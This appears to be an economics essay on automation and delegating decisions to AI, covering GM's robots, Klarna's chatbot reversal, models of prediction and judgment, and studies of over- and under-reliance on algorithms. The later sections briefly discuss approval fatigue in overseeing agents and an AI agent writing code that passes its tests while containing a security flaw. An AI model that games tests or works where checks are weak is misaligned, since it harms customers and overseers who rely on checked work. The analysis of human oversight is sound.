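Weekly output had more than doubled in three months, but not all of this came from using fewer robots. Tesla said the line in the tent made about a fifth of the cars that week, or roughly 1,000. It had also been fixing problems with battery production in Nevada and pushing to meet a deadline that investors were watching. Still, Tesla found it quicker to add people than to get the original machines working, the opposite of what it had planned.

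### Klarna and other AI reversals

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known example with AI. In 2024 it said that its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time customer service agents (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025 it said that it had gone too far and was recruiting people again (Fortune, 2025). Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had suffered (quoted in CX Dive).

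This was a partial reversal, because Klarna kept the assistant. CX Dive reported that by November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. If these figures are accurate, Klarna was right to use AI for customer service but used it for too many calls.

AI also explains less of Klarna's shrinking workforce than the headlines suggest. Computer Weekly reports that Klarna went from about 5,500 employees in 2022 to under 3,000 in 2025, mostly by not replacing people who left. But it had already laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna was still paying a few thousand customer service agents at outside companies, so many of the agents whose work the AI took over were probably never Klarna employees. Klarna was also preparing to sell shares to the public,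 so it had good reason to tell investors an impressive story about AI.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed its mind much faster. In July 2025, it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls, but the union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August, the bank apologised, offered the workers their jobs back and admitted it had not properly considered whether it still needed them. AI does seem to have been the reason for these cuts, though 45 jobs is very few for a bank with tens of thousands of employees.

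It is hard to know how common such mistakes are. Fortune cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return, and even fewer spread across the company. But a project can earn less than its promoters promised and still be worthwhile. Trying several projects and keeping one can also be a sensible way to learn. If four trials cost 1 each and the one that works earns 10, the company is 6 better off. The survey would be evidence of excessive automation only if companies had kept the three failures or had already dismissed the people they would need if the trials failed.

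### Why the savings looked bigger than they were

Robert Lutz, a former senior executive at GM, Chrysler and Ford, blamed American manufacturers' accounting. In his view, they counted the wages they saved on assembly workers but left out the cost of technicians and machines and the loss of flexibility.

Suppose a plant replaces 100 assembly workers who cost $40,000 a year each. The accounts show a saving of $4 million. But the robots cost $1.5 million a year, and the plant needs 30 technicians at $60,000 each, which adds $1.8 million, so the true saving is $0.7 million. If sales fell by half, the plant could have halved its old crew and paid $2 million, but the robots and technicians would still cost $3.3 million. The robots save money only if the plant runs above about 83% of its capacity, and some of GM's automated plants ran at 50%.

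When a firm automates customer service, the savings on salaries appear in the next quarter's accounts, but customers who get bad answers may leave a year later without giving a reason.

Companies also don't know everything their workers know, since much of it is tacit knowledge that people use but have never written down. MacDuffie and Krafcik point out that every complicated machine has its own quirks. In traditional plants, outside specialists got new machines running and took what they had learned with them when they left. Lean plants often gave this job to the workers who would use the machines, and so kept the knowledge. When Hamtramck later asked its assemblers to look at the designs for two new Cadillacs, they suggested almost 300 changes. A company that has already replaced its assemblers can't get such suggestions from them.

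Some of those changes removed work that a less careful company would have automated. The bumper system on one of the Cadillacs went from 217 fasteners to 34. When GM compared one of its plants with a Ford plant, it traced 41% of the productivity gap to the design of the cars. GM's front bumper had a hundred parts, compared with ten in Ford's. Tesla had struggled for months with a robot that placed fluffy mats on top of the battery, which is easy to do by hand. Musk told investors in May 2018 that Tesla had then tested the car without the mats and found that it was no noisier, so the job was unnecessary.

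The people who choose the machines may also gain from them when the company doesn't. In the first half of the 1980s, magazines called Smith a visionary and gave him awards before the results were known. Tuck's case study describes an industry where people asked each other how many robots they had, which makes having few risky for an executive. A manager who fails after buying the same machines as everyone else can say the whole industry was wrong, but one who wrongly refuses them has no such excuse.

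GM's directors had several years in which they could have stopped him. But insiders held up to 41% of the seats, three in five outside directors owned fewer than 1,000 shares, and a retired member said that everyone took unanimity for granted. The directors kept approving the spending after the company's own studies showed little progress.

A firm can lose money by automating even if its managers are honest and its estimates are right on average. Suppose a worker costs 19 an hour and every machine really costs 20. The firm estimates that cost at 18 half the time and at 22 the other half. It buys only when the estimate is 18, so it loses 1 an hour on every machine it buys. To avoid this, it has to be more suspicious of attractive estimates than unattractive ones, or try one machine before it orders a hundred. MacDuffie and Krafcik observed that the best carmakers reorganised their plants first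 and added most of their automation later, which also gave them time to learn what the machines could do.

### Why a tax wouldn't have helped

GM's shareholders bore much of the cost of its mistake. Between 1981 and 1987, GM's share price rose 35%, while Ford's market value increased sevenfold. The case differs from the externalities in earlier sections, where the firm gains from automating and would do the same again.

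A Pigouvian tax wouldn't give a firm like GM the information it lacks. In the first section's example, where the worker costs 20 and the right tax is 5, a firm that expects a machine to cost 12 buys it despite the tax. If the machine turns out to cost 22, the tax only adds to the loss. A higher tax might have stopped the purchase, but it would also have stopped firms from buying machines that really cost 12.

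A firm's mistake can also hurt other people. GM's losses on its American cars hastened its plan to close 11 factories, and a Detroit councillor estimated that clearing the land for GM's Hamtramck plant could cost the city $200 million. The people affected would have had a complaint even if GM had made money.

Whether a bad chatbot hurts the company that uses it depends on how easily customers can leave. If they go to a competitor, the company loses money and has a reason to fix the service. But when moving a mortgage or a phone number is too much trouble, customers stay and put up with most of the harm while the company keeps the savings, so the chatbot may not be a mistake from the company's point of view.

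### When competition corrects the mistake

Tesla changed course within a year of starting production. It had publicly promised a number of cars per week, anyone could see that it was missing the target, and it couldn't afford to miss it for long. (A bad decision by a program may be much harder to notice than a car that doesn't leave the factory.)

GM had better evidence but acted on it far more slowly. It owned half of NUMMI, so it could see what the same workers could do under different managers. But when the MIT researchers visited Framingham, a manager who had just toured NUMMI told them that it must have secret repair areas and stocks of parts behind the plant. Womack and colleagues thought that GM had failed to change because its wealth protected it from its mistakes and, unlike Ford in the early 1980s, it had never come close to collapse. According to WardsAuto's *Getting It Right*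 (2002), GM cut its assembly time from 31.59 hours per vehicle in 1997 to 26.75 in 2000, but by then Smith had been gone for a decade.

Competition can correct an industry even if the firm that made the mistake never changes, because customers move to companies that do better. This requires at least one competitor that has done something different. If every American carmaker had bought the same robots and there had been no Japanese imports, customers would have had nowhere better to go, and GM might have concluded that cars were expensive to make. Imitation is therefore worse than the same number of independent mistakes. Correction also depends on whether the firm can reverse its decision. Klarna could recruit new agents within months, but a company that has lost its only experts in an old system may not be able to replace them at any price.

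### The same plant, with four times the robots

Failed automation makes a better story than automation that works, so business books describe robots that paint each other and not a welding robot that has done its job for twenty years. Firms also reject machines that would save them money. Suppose a machine costs 18 an hour, a worker costs 19, and the firm is equally likely to estimate the machine's cost at 16 or 20. It will choose the worker half the time, losing 1 an hour each time without anyone finding out.

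Heavy automation later succeeded at Hamtramck itself. The plant's manager recalled that simply removing unproven or misplaced technology had improved production. Between 1986 and 1991, productivity rose by 65% and defects per car fell by 73%. The plant then kept automating, and by 2001 it had more than 1,100 robots, over four times as many as GM had planned at the opening. Automotive Design & Production reported that the plant had cut its time per car from 43.1 hours to 30.4 and become one of the most efficient luxury car plants. GM now described the robots as support for the workers, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from this new attitude, because the robots were also better and GM had spent fifteen years learning to use them.

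Building a car now takes 50–70% fewer hours of labour than in the 1980s, according to an estimate by Marick Masters of Wayne State University quoted in the Miami Herald. Smith was right that machines would do much more of the work, but he bought them before they were reliable and before his factories were ready for them. The firms that reversed their AI automation in 2025 may also have been right about the technology but too early. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank found out what the chatbots of that time couldn't do, and companies that make the same choice today are buying much better ones.

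## What changes when a firm hands over judgment instead of a task?

GM could check a robot's paintwork by looking at the car. Decisions are harder to check, because two sensible people who know the same facts may choose differently if they want different things. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision into prediction and judgment. Prediction means using data to estimate something unknown, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. Judgment means working out how much each possible outcome is worth. A bank that is certain a payment is fraudulent refuses it. If the bank is only 90% sure, it has to weigh the harm of paying a thief against the harm of turning away an honest customer.

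Agrawal and colleagues argue that the advances behind modern AI are all advances in prediction. In one of their examples, a program reads a scan and reports about a two in three chance that a mass in the patient's liver is benign. Better predictions should mean fewer biopsies, because doctors can rule out cancer with more confidence. But a doctor can't decide whether to do a biopsy on this patient from the prediction alone. The decision also depends on how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed cancer.

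### A hotel and a group booking

Suppose a hotel can accept a group booking or keep the rooms for its usual guests, who bring in 60. The group is equally likely to be a wedding party or a sales conference, and the travel agent hasn't said which. A group that suits the hotel is worth 100 and one that doesn't is worth 0. The owner hasn't yet worked out which kinds suit the hotel. To do that, she would have to think about bar sales, noise and how much her regular guests will put up with. Until she does, each kind has an even chance of being suitable.

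She uses a forecast to predict which kind of group is coming, and judgment to work out what each kind is worth. The table shows what the hotel earns on average.

| | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Owner doesn't know what each kind is worth | 60 | 60 |
| Owner knows what each kind is worth | 70 | 80 |

The forecast alone is useless. If the owner learns that a wedding party is coming, but not whether weddings suit her, accepting is worth only 50 on average and she still refuses. Judgment alone helps a little, because a quarter of the time she finds that both kinds of group suit her and can accept without knowing which is coming. If only one kind suits her, accepting is again worth 50 on average and she refuses. With both, she accepts whenever the coming group suits her, which is half the time.

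The forecast therefore doubles the value of knowing the payoffs, from 10 to 20. In general, let *S* be what the safe choice pays, *R* what the risky choice pays if it suits, and *v* the chance that it suits in any given situation. If the safe choice is better whenever the owner is unsure, knowing the payoffs is worth

*v*² × (*R* − *S*)

without a forecast and

*v* × (*R* − *S*)

with one. The second amount is larger because *v* is less than 1. A forecast that is available for only half the bookings raises the value of judgment from 10 to 15.

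Judgment also takes time. Suppose working out what one kind of group is worth lowers the owner's payoff by 8. Without a forecast, she may study a kind that isn't coming. The best she can do by studying is then 59.5, so she takes the safe 60. With a forecast, she studies only the kind that is coming and earns 72. A better forecast can therefore give people more thinking to do. Agrawal and colleagues find an exception when judgment is very easy, because the owner can then value both kinds in advance and needs the forecast less.

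### When can a program make the whole decision?

A program that predicts well can make the whole decision once someone has told it what to do in each situation. Agrawal and colleagues think this is why self-driving cars became possible. Most people can say what a car should do when a child runs into the road, and the hard part was getting the car to recognise the child.

One prediction is that people will keep the decisions that come up too rarely for anyone to have written a rule but often enough to be worth thinking about. More common situations are easy to automate because someone has already worked out the best response. Very unusual ones can be easy too, because nobody knows anything better than a standard response, such as refusing the booking, and a program can do that as well as a person. If this is right, the complexity of a job does little to protect it from automation.

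At first, better prediction gives people more of these middle decisions to make, because they can tell which situation they are in. But each decision also leaves a record that a firm can use to automate later ones. After 500 group booking requests, a program could learn which ones the hotel's owner accepts, even if she has never explained why. It would also copy her mistakes, and if she opened a spa for people who want quiet, it would keep accepting weddings.

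The same limit applies when a firm delegates to people. Agrawal and colleagues point out that writing a contract is much like writing a program, since both require specifying in advance what should happen in each case. A firm can pay a contractor a fixed price for work it can specify. For work that needs judgment, it may have to cover the contractor's costs instead, or rely on trust and its own impression of the results.

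### AI as a bicycle for the mind

Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind because it lets people do more with the same effort. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) use the comparison to model someone who improves a piece of work step by step. They add a second kind of judgment, opportunity judgment, which is the ability to notice that something could be better. They now call the first kind, working out what a result is worth, payoff judgment. Both differ from the skill of carrying out the improvement.

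AI replaces some of that skill. It also makes opportunity judgment more valuable, because a person gains more from each improvement they notice. It usually makes payoff judgment more valuable too, unless people put in so much less effort with the tool that they succeed less often and have fewer good results to recognise.

Some evidence for this comes from a university debating competition, where Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen students. The tool made weaker debaters clearer, and it made stronger ones more credible and better at rebutting their opponents. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as AI replacing skill and adding to judgment, though the experiment didn't measure the two separately.

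In their model, a fully automated program adapts less well than a person does because someone has to specify its judgment before the work begins. A small disadvantage can matter a lot because it compounds. Suppose a designer has an 80% chance of noticing each further improvement to a product, and stops when she can't find one. She makes four improvements on average. A program with a 60% chance makes only 1.5. Its chance is a quarter lower, but it would have to gain 2.7 times as much from each improvement to match her.

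Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools may make firms less willing to automate completely, because they make people with judgment more productive. They note that AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone switching fully.

The conclusion depends on the tool improving while the program's judgment stays the same. With AI, one advance often improves both. If the program's chance of detecting an improvement rose from 60% to 76%, it would make 3.2 improvements on average. It would then need to gain only about 26% more from each improvement than the designer does, which a firm could easily get from lower costs.

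### Do AI agents acquire judgment too?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a stronger version of this objection. They argue that as AI systems learn to plan and act alone, they take over the judgment that Agrawal and colleagues reserve for people. They call the program's handicap a "retreating frontier". In their view, AI can learn any task whose result people can measure, however much training or prestige it used to require. People's time to check the work then becomes the scarce resource.

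If the hotel's owner records the profit and guest reviews from every group, a program can learn from them what a wedding is worth to her, perhaps better than she can. This kind of judgment is another prediction. In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that AI couldn't work out what people value, but a language model can now make a reasonable guess from a few sentences about the hotel.

If the owner has to choose between a profitable hotel and a quiet one, past bookings can't settle the choice, because it depends on what she wants. A program can predict what she would say, but if she has never made up her mind, there may be nothing to predict. Catalini and colleagues expect people to keep an advantage in three roles, one of which is settling conflicts between values.

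Some decisions fall between these two cases because they have better and worse answers that are hard to score. In the METR tests described earlier, AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so this kind of judgment still seems to be a weakness. Neither economic model can be used to predict how long that will last.

### Who really decides?

A firm can keep the right to make a decision and still lose control of it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

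This can be rational. Suppose a manager can overrule her subordinate but knows much less than he does about the available projects. If she picks one herself, it may be a disaster. His favourite project may not be the best one for her, but if their interests overlap enough, she does better to approve it. He then has real authority over the choice, and he has more of it the busier she is.

Keeping formal authority has a cost, because people make less effort to find good projects if someone may overrule them. Suppose the manager has a 50% chance of finding her own best project, which is worth 100 to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth 80 to her on average. If she can overrule him, he finds one 45% of the time. She uses it only when she has found nothing herself, so she gets

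0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.45 × 80 = 68

If she gives him the decision outright, he works harder and finds a project 70% of the time. She can still suggest her own when he finds nothing, so she gets

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 71

Delegating is slightly better here, even though she loses control. If she already knew the business well enough to find her best project 80% of the time, she would get at least 80 by keeping the decision and exactly 80 by delegating it, so she should keep it.

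Aghion and Tirole conclude that managers should tend to delegate decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the subordinate, and should keep the decisions where their interests and the subordinate's diverge most. This fits what companies do. Headquarters usually controls long-term investment and advertising but lets divisions handle their own purchasing.

A manager who approves 200 prices a day from a pricing program is like the busy manager in the model. She has formal authority, since she can change any price, but the program has most of the real authority. A firm may hand over real authority without deciding to. Catalini and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick, a researcher who studies AI at work, on employees who secretly use AI and present the results to their managers as their own.

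The company that supplies the AI may also gain real authority. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that a language model's recommendations depend partly on alignment training, in which the developer trains it toward values such as safety and honesty. A firm that rents the model can change its instructions but not this training. Park gave 20 business decisions, each with two options, to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before alignment training and one from after.

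The trained version of Llama was much less likely to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The commercial models were at least as rigid. In a separate task, alignment training changed which groups the model put first, such as customers or employees. A hotel owner who asks a model whether to accept a wedding booking may therefore get the developer's view of how much her staff's weekend matters. She may not notice, because the answer comes with plausible reasons.

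Some of this rigidity is useful. A model that dropped its safety advice whenever a manager mentioned a deadline would be worse, and Park acknowledges that the same limits prevent both harmful and legitimate changes. A firm can also choose another supplier or train an open model itself. But it can't tell that a model's judgments conflict with its goals until it knows what those goals are, so a firm that has never worked out its own payoffs is the most likely to adopt someone else's.

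### Why a firm may leave decisions with a worse predictor

In Aghion and Tirole's model, giving a subordinate authority encourages them to find things out. The people who work with a program still need that encouragement, even though the program doesn't. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans showed in 2020 that the need to motivate people can be a reason to leave a decision with a person. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article on their work (2020) compared the danger of relying on AI to falling asleep at the wheel. Athey said that "organizations need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does parts of their jobs.

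Suppose a hotel chain earns 100 from each right decision and nothing from a wrong one. Its AI is right 85% of the time. A local manager who looks into a case finds the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise guesses between two options, so on her own she is right 80% of the time, less often than the AI.

If the AI decides, the manager has no reason to look into anything, and the chain earns 85. If the manager decides, she does look, because her findings will count. When she finds the answer, she sometimes chooses what suits her instead, so the chain earns 95 on average. When she doesn't find it, she follows the AI. The chain earns

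0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 85 = 91

The chain therefore does better with the manager in charge, even though the AI predicts better and she doesn't always act in the chain's interest. In this example, the AI should decide only if it is right more than 95% of the time.

A better AI can make the chain worse off. Suppose the manager stops looking once the AI is right more than 86% of the time, because following it is then nearly as good and much less work. With an AI that is right 88% of the time, the chain earns 88, less than the 91 it earned with the weaker AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans find that a firm that needs its people to put in effort may be right to invest less in its AI's reliability, or even to choose an AI with some bias.

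The chain wouldn't need any of this if it could see whether the manager had looked for the information. It could then pay her for it and let the AI use it to decide. The argument is also weaker if an AI agent can phone the suppliers and read the local news itself. It is strongest for information that people learn only by being there, such as a feud between two families who have both booked for the same weekend.

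This makes under-delegation hard to recognise. A firm that keeps a person in charge of a decision, even though AI predicts better, may be making a mistake, or it may be accepting worse predictions to keep information it would otherwise lose.

### Evidence that people delegate too little

Several well-known studies find that people keep decisions they would do better to hand over. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines 15 firms that introduced a computerised job test for low-skilled service workers. The firms' 131 locations adopted the test at different times, so the paper compares locations that had it with locations that didn't yet. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer.

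Managers could still overrule the test, but among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. This suggests that managers were not generally noticing something useful that the test had missed. Hoffman and colleagues also used data from firms that recorded output per hour to check whether these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers, and concluded that this was unlikely to explain the result. By the firms' own standard, then, managers had too much discretion.

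A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about judges in New York City, who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases to predict who would fail to return to court. The algorithm is hard to test because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers compared strict and lenient judges with similar cases. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would jail, and the researchers could see what those people did.

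In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. This benchmark is closer to what is best for society than to what serves the judges' own interests.

A judge might have good reasons to release someone whom the algorithm rates as risky, for example because a mother would lose her job if she were jailed. Weighing that harm against the risk is judgment in Agrawal and colleagues' sense, and a prediction of whether she will miss court doesn't include it. Kleinberg and colleagues couldn't test every aim a judge might have, but they tested some others, such as preventing violent crime or reducing racial disparities, and found that the algorithm could improve on those too.

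Some people should be able to overrule an algorithm. In 2023, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied a bail system where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it. When overruling it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A rule that gives every judge the same discretion therefore either lets most judges make worse decisions than the algorithm or stops the best judges from improving on it.

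In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, 180 radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's medical history. Seeing the history made them more accurate on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. They gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own opinions, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have them work together.

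Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than a human. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's. The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers, even slightly.

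The aversion isn't universal. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Participants in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues had seen the algorithm fail, which may explain much of the difference. People may therefore trust a new system too much at first, then too little after they see it make a few errors.

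These studies usually test algorithms that work well, because otherwise people would gain nothing from following them. The results therefore show that people underuse good advice, but not whether they can spot bad advice. The studies also cover narrow programs that make one kind of prediction, whereas modern AI gives recommendations on almost anything and explains them fluently.

We have less evidence about language models, but some of it supports the same conclusion. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors may have ignored good answers or not known how to ask for them. The cases were also neat written summaries, which are easier for a language model to handle than a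 real patient. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the gain from delegating may now be larger.

In a 2025 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky, people judged whether factual claims were true, with help from an AI. They gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge and partly because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in those uncertain cases barely helped.

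The participants therefore relied on the AI too little when they chose their answers, but they left more of the work to it. A firm that only counts how often its staff overrule the AI could miss the drop in effort, which is the problem Athey, Bryan and Gans warned about.

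## When does it pay to delegate more to AI than is good for others?

Most people in the last section's studies did worse because they relied on AI too little. But a person can also benefit from relying on it too much when other people bear most of the harm from its errors. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Looking up the cases would have taken the lawyers some time, while their client and the court bore much of the risk. The same conflict of interest can arise between a worker and an employer, and between a firm and people outside it.

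### Saving effort at the employer's expense

AI can do one task very well and fail at another that looks almost the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans 2026) represents this by placing tasks along a line. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the ones in between. Its errors are therefore largest in the middle of wide gaps, but users don't know where those gaps are.

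Suppose writing a report takes a worker effort that she values at 25. The AI's reports are sometimes excellent and sometimes wrong, and on average they are worth 15 less to her employer than hers. Even if she minds the employer's loss as much as her own effort, she lets the AI write the report, because that leaves her 10 ahead. The employer wants her to delegate only if the AI's reports are on average at least as good as hers. But she also delegates when they are worse by less than the effort she saves, and Gans calls this over-delegation.

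The worker delegates too much by the employer's benchmark but not by society's, which also counts her effort. Delegating saves 25 in effort for a loss of 15. Society loses only if she cares less about errors than Gans assumes.

An employer can also adopt too much AI by mistake. Gans compares the AI to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, with the longer spans more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on the longer ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. An employer that tolerates an average of up to 6 metres would approve the bridge if it counted each span once in its test. Its workers would then meet more errors than it expected. A better test would fix this, but a worker who saves effort by delegating has little reason to ask for one.

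Checking helps most when the AI is almost good enough. By Gans's formula, an AI that is worth nothing on average would be worth about a third as much as one that never errs if people could see which tasks it was safe for. Such checks are worthwhile only if they cost less than that gain.

### Delegating without checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who cares less about errors than her employer does. She can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. With the paper's default numbers, she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to her and 26 to her employer. Suppose doing the task herself takes effort worth 3, of which her employer bears 30%, for example through her pay. The table shows what changes if she delegates and doesn't check.

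| | Worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Effort saved | +3.0 | +0.9 |
| Lower chance of success | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Total | +1.6 | −1.7 |

She delegates, and the employer is worse off than if it had never given her the AI. If the two totals are comparable, their joint loss is only 0.1. With an AI that succeeded 66% of the time, they would jointly gain 0.3, although the employer would still lose 1.4. As in Gans's model, an employer's complaint that its staff rely too much on AI doesn't prove that they do so by society's standard.

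The worker would still delegate unchecked work even if success mattered as much to her as to the employer. She would lose 2.6 from the AI's extra errors but save 3 in effort. She would stop only if success were worth more than 30 to her.

Her skill at checking matters more. Huang and colleagues rate this skill from 0 to 1 in their example. Below about 0.19, this worker would find errors so slowly that she doesn't look for them. Between about 0.19 and 0.37, she does check, but too little for the employer to come out ahead. At 1, she catches 56% of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks herself, which raises the success rate to 80%, and the employer gains 1.8 instead of losing 1.7.

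### Why a better AI can make things worse

Workers in this model either do every task themselves or delegate them all, because each task a worker delegates brings her the same gain or loss. A worker who is poor at checking loses 1.4 per task from the AI's extra errors. She does all the tasks herself if each takes effort worth 1.39, but delegates them all if each takes 1.41, and the employer then loses about 2.2 on each. A firm could therefore see no problem for months and then a large one after a very small change.

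An improvement in the AI can cause the same switch. Suppose saving the effort is worth 1 to the worker, so she keeps the task when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, she loses only 0.7 from the lower success rate by delegating, which is less than the effort she saves, so she hands over the work. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer loses 1.0. The employer loses from the switch only while the AI is worse than the worker, and gains from it once the AI also succeeds 75% of the time.

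Getting better at checking can also hurt the employer. When the same worker's checking skill passes about 0.35, she starts to delegate the task and check the AI's work instead of doing it herself. She doesn't yet catch enough errors to make up for the AI's weakness, so the employer loses 0.2.

Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible, not to match a real workplace. In an extension of the model where handing over more of the work becomes increasingly awkward, some workers delegate only part of it and the switch is more gradual. Weak checkers still over-delegate under this and several other changes to the model.

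Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data on clinicians reading X-rays, using one clinician as an example. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts completely on 17 of 38 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician matched them on 15 and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them on 14. This looks like the trade in the table, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and they don't present the example as a test of their theory.

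### Paying someone to stay alert

An experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported in 2022 gives better evidence. He asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from their résumés, and gave some of them a better AI than others. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, were more likely to accept its recommendation, and were less accurate than those with the worse AI. They may have been saving themselves effort in a way that was worse for someone else, or they may have trusted the AI too much.

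Employers can pay people to check AI's work, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed in 2025 that this can become more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a worker must gain at least 1 for checking a task to be worth the effort, and checking catches every error. The firm sees only whether the final result is right, so it pays her a bonus when it is. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking raises her chance of the bonus from 80% to 100%, so a bonus of 5 is just enough. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, she would get the bonus 98% of the time without checking, so the bonus has to be 50.

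Now suppose an error costs the firm 1,000. With the worse AI, the firm pays 5 a task and has no errors. With the better AI, unchecked errors cost an average of 20 a task, which is less than the bonus of 50, so the firm stops paying for checks. Its cost per task is then four times as high as with the worse AI, even though the effort of checking is only 1.

The firm can avoid this if it can observe the checking directly. If it can tell real errors from false alarms, it could pay her 50 for each real error she finds, which would cost only 1 per task on average. It could also plant errors and reward people for finding them, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. In the model of Huang and colleagues, even a small reward for checking reduces the employer's loss. For a worker whose effort is worth 3 and whose checking skill is 0.3, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.2,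 including the cost of the reward.

AI agents take many steps, which makes their work harder to check than a single recommendation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", where people who must approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They argue from earlier research and users' reports, not new data. In one study they cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

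Such shortcuts can be sensible, since the time spent reading every line may outweigh the harm from the errors. Data that Anthropic published in early 2026 on its coding agent are also mixed. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have changed how they supervised it rather than supervising it less.

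Misplaced trust in AI can do a lot of harm. In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants one task designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Current models would do much better on that task, but they still fail at others, and people still have to guess which ones.

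### When outsiders pay for the errors

A worker and an employer can renegotiate, and an employer who notices a worker delegating too much to AI can change the pay or take away the AI. People outside the firm usually can't do any of this. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to make the conflict between firms and outsiders much worse, because checking work will stay expensive even as AI makes doing it cheap.

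In their model, AI gets cheaper as computing power and data grow. The cost of checking depends on the checker's pay and experience, and on how long errors take to appear. A programmer finds out almost immediately that code won't run, but an investor may wait years to learn that a start-up was a bad investment. Experience makes checking faster, though not always cheaper. If an expert checks twice as fast as a colleague but earns three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

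A firm checks a task only if checking costs no more than it is willing to spend, so many tasks will be cheap for AI to do but too expensive for people to check. To measure the work that looks useful but isn't, Catalini and colleagues multiply the amount of AI work by the share nobody checks and by the extent to which AI departs from what people want. If AI agents do 1,000 hours of work, 40% of it goes unchecked and a tenth of that departs from what people want, the result is 40 hours of such work. For example, an agent might write software that passes every test but contains a security flaw. The firm can sell the software today, and its customers learn about the flaw when someone breaks in.

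The measure is rough, since an hour of slightly clumsy writing does far less harm than an hour spent creating a security flaw.

### What the argument proves

Catalini and colleagues conclude that deploying AI without checking it becomes "privately rational" for firms. They prove only that, as computing power grows, AI becomes cheap enough for every task, while human experience limits the share of tasks that people can afford to check. This result follows almost directly from their assumption that more computing power makes AI cheaper but doesn't make human checking cheaper.

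They don't derive the firm's decision to use AI without checks. In the core model, every task that AI can do more cheaply than a person goes to AI, whether or not anyone can check the work. They take wages and spending on checks as given, and leave the full formal treatment of these markets to a later version. But a firm that can't afford to check an AI could keep the worker instead.

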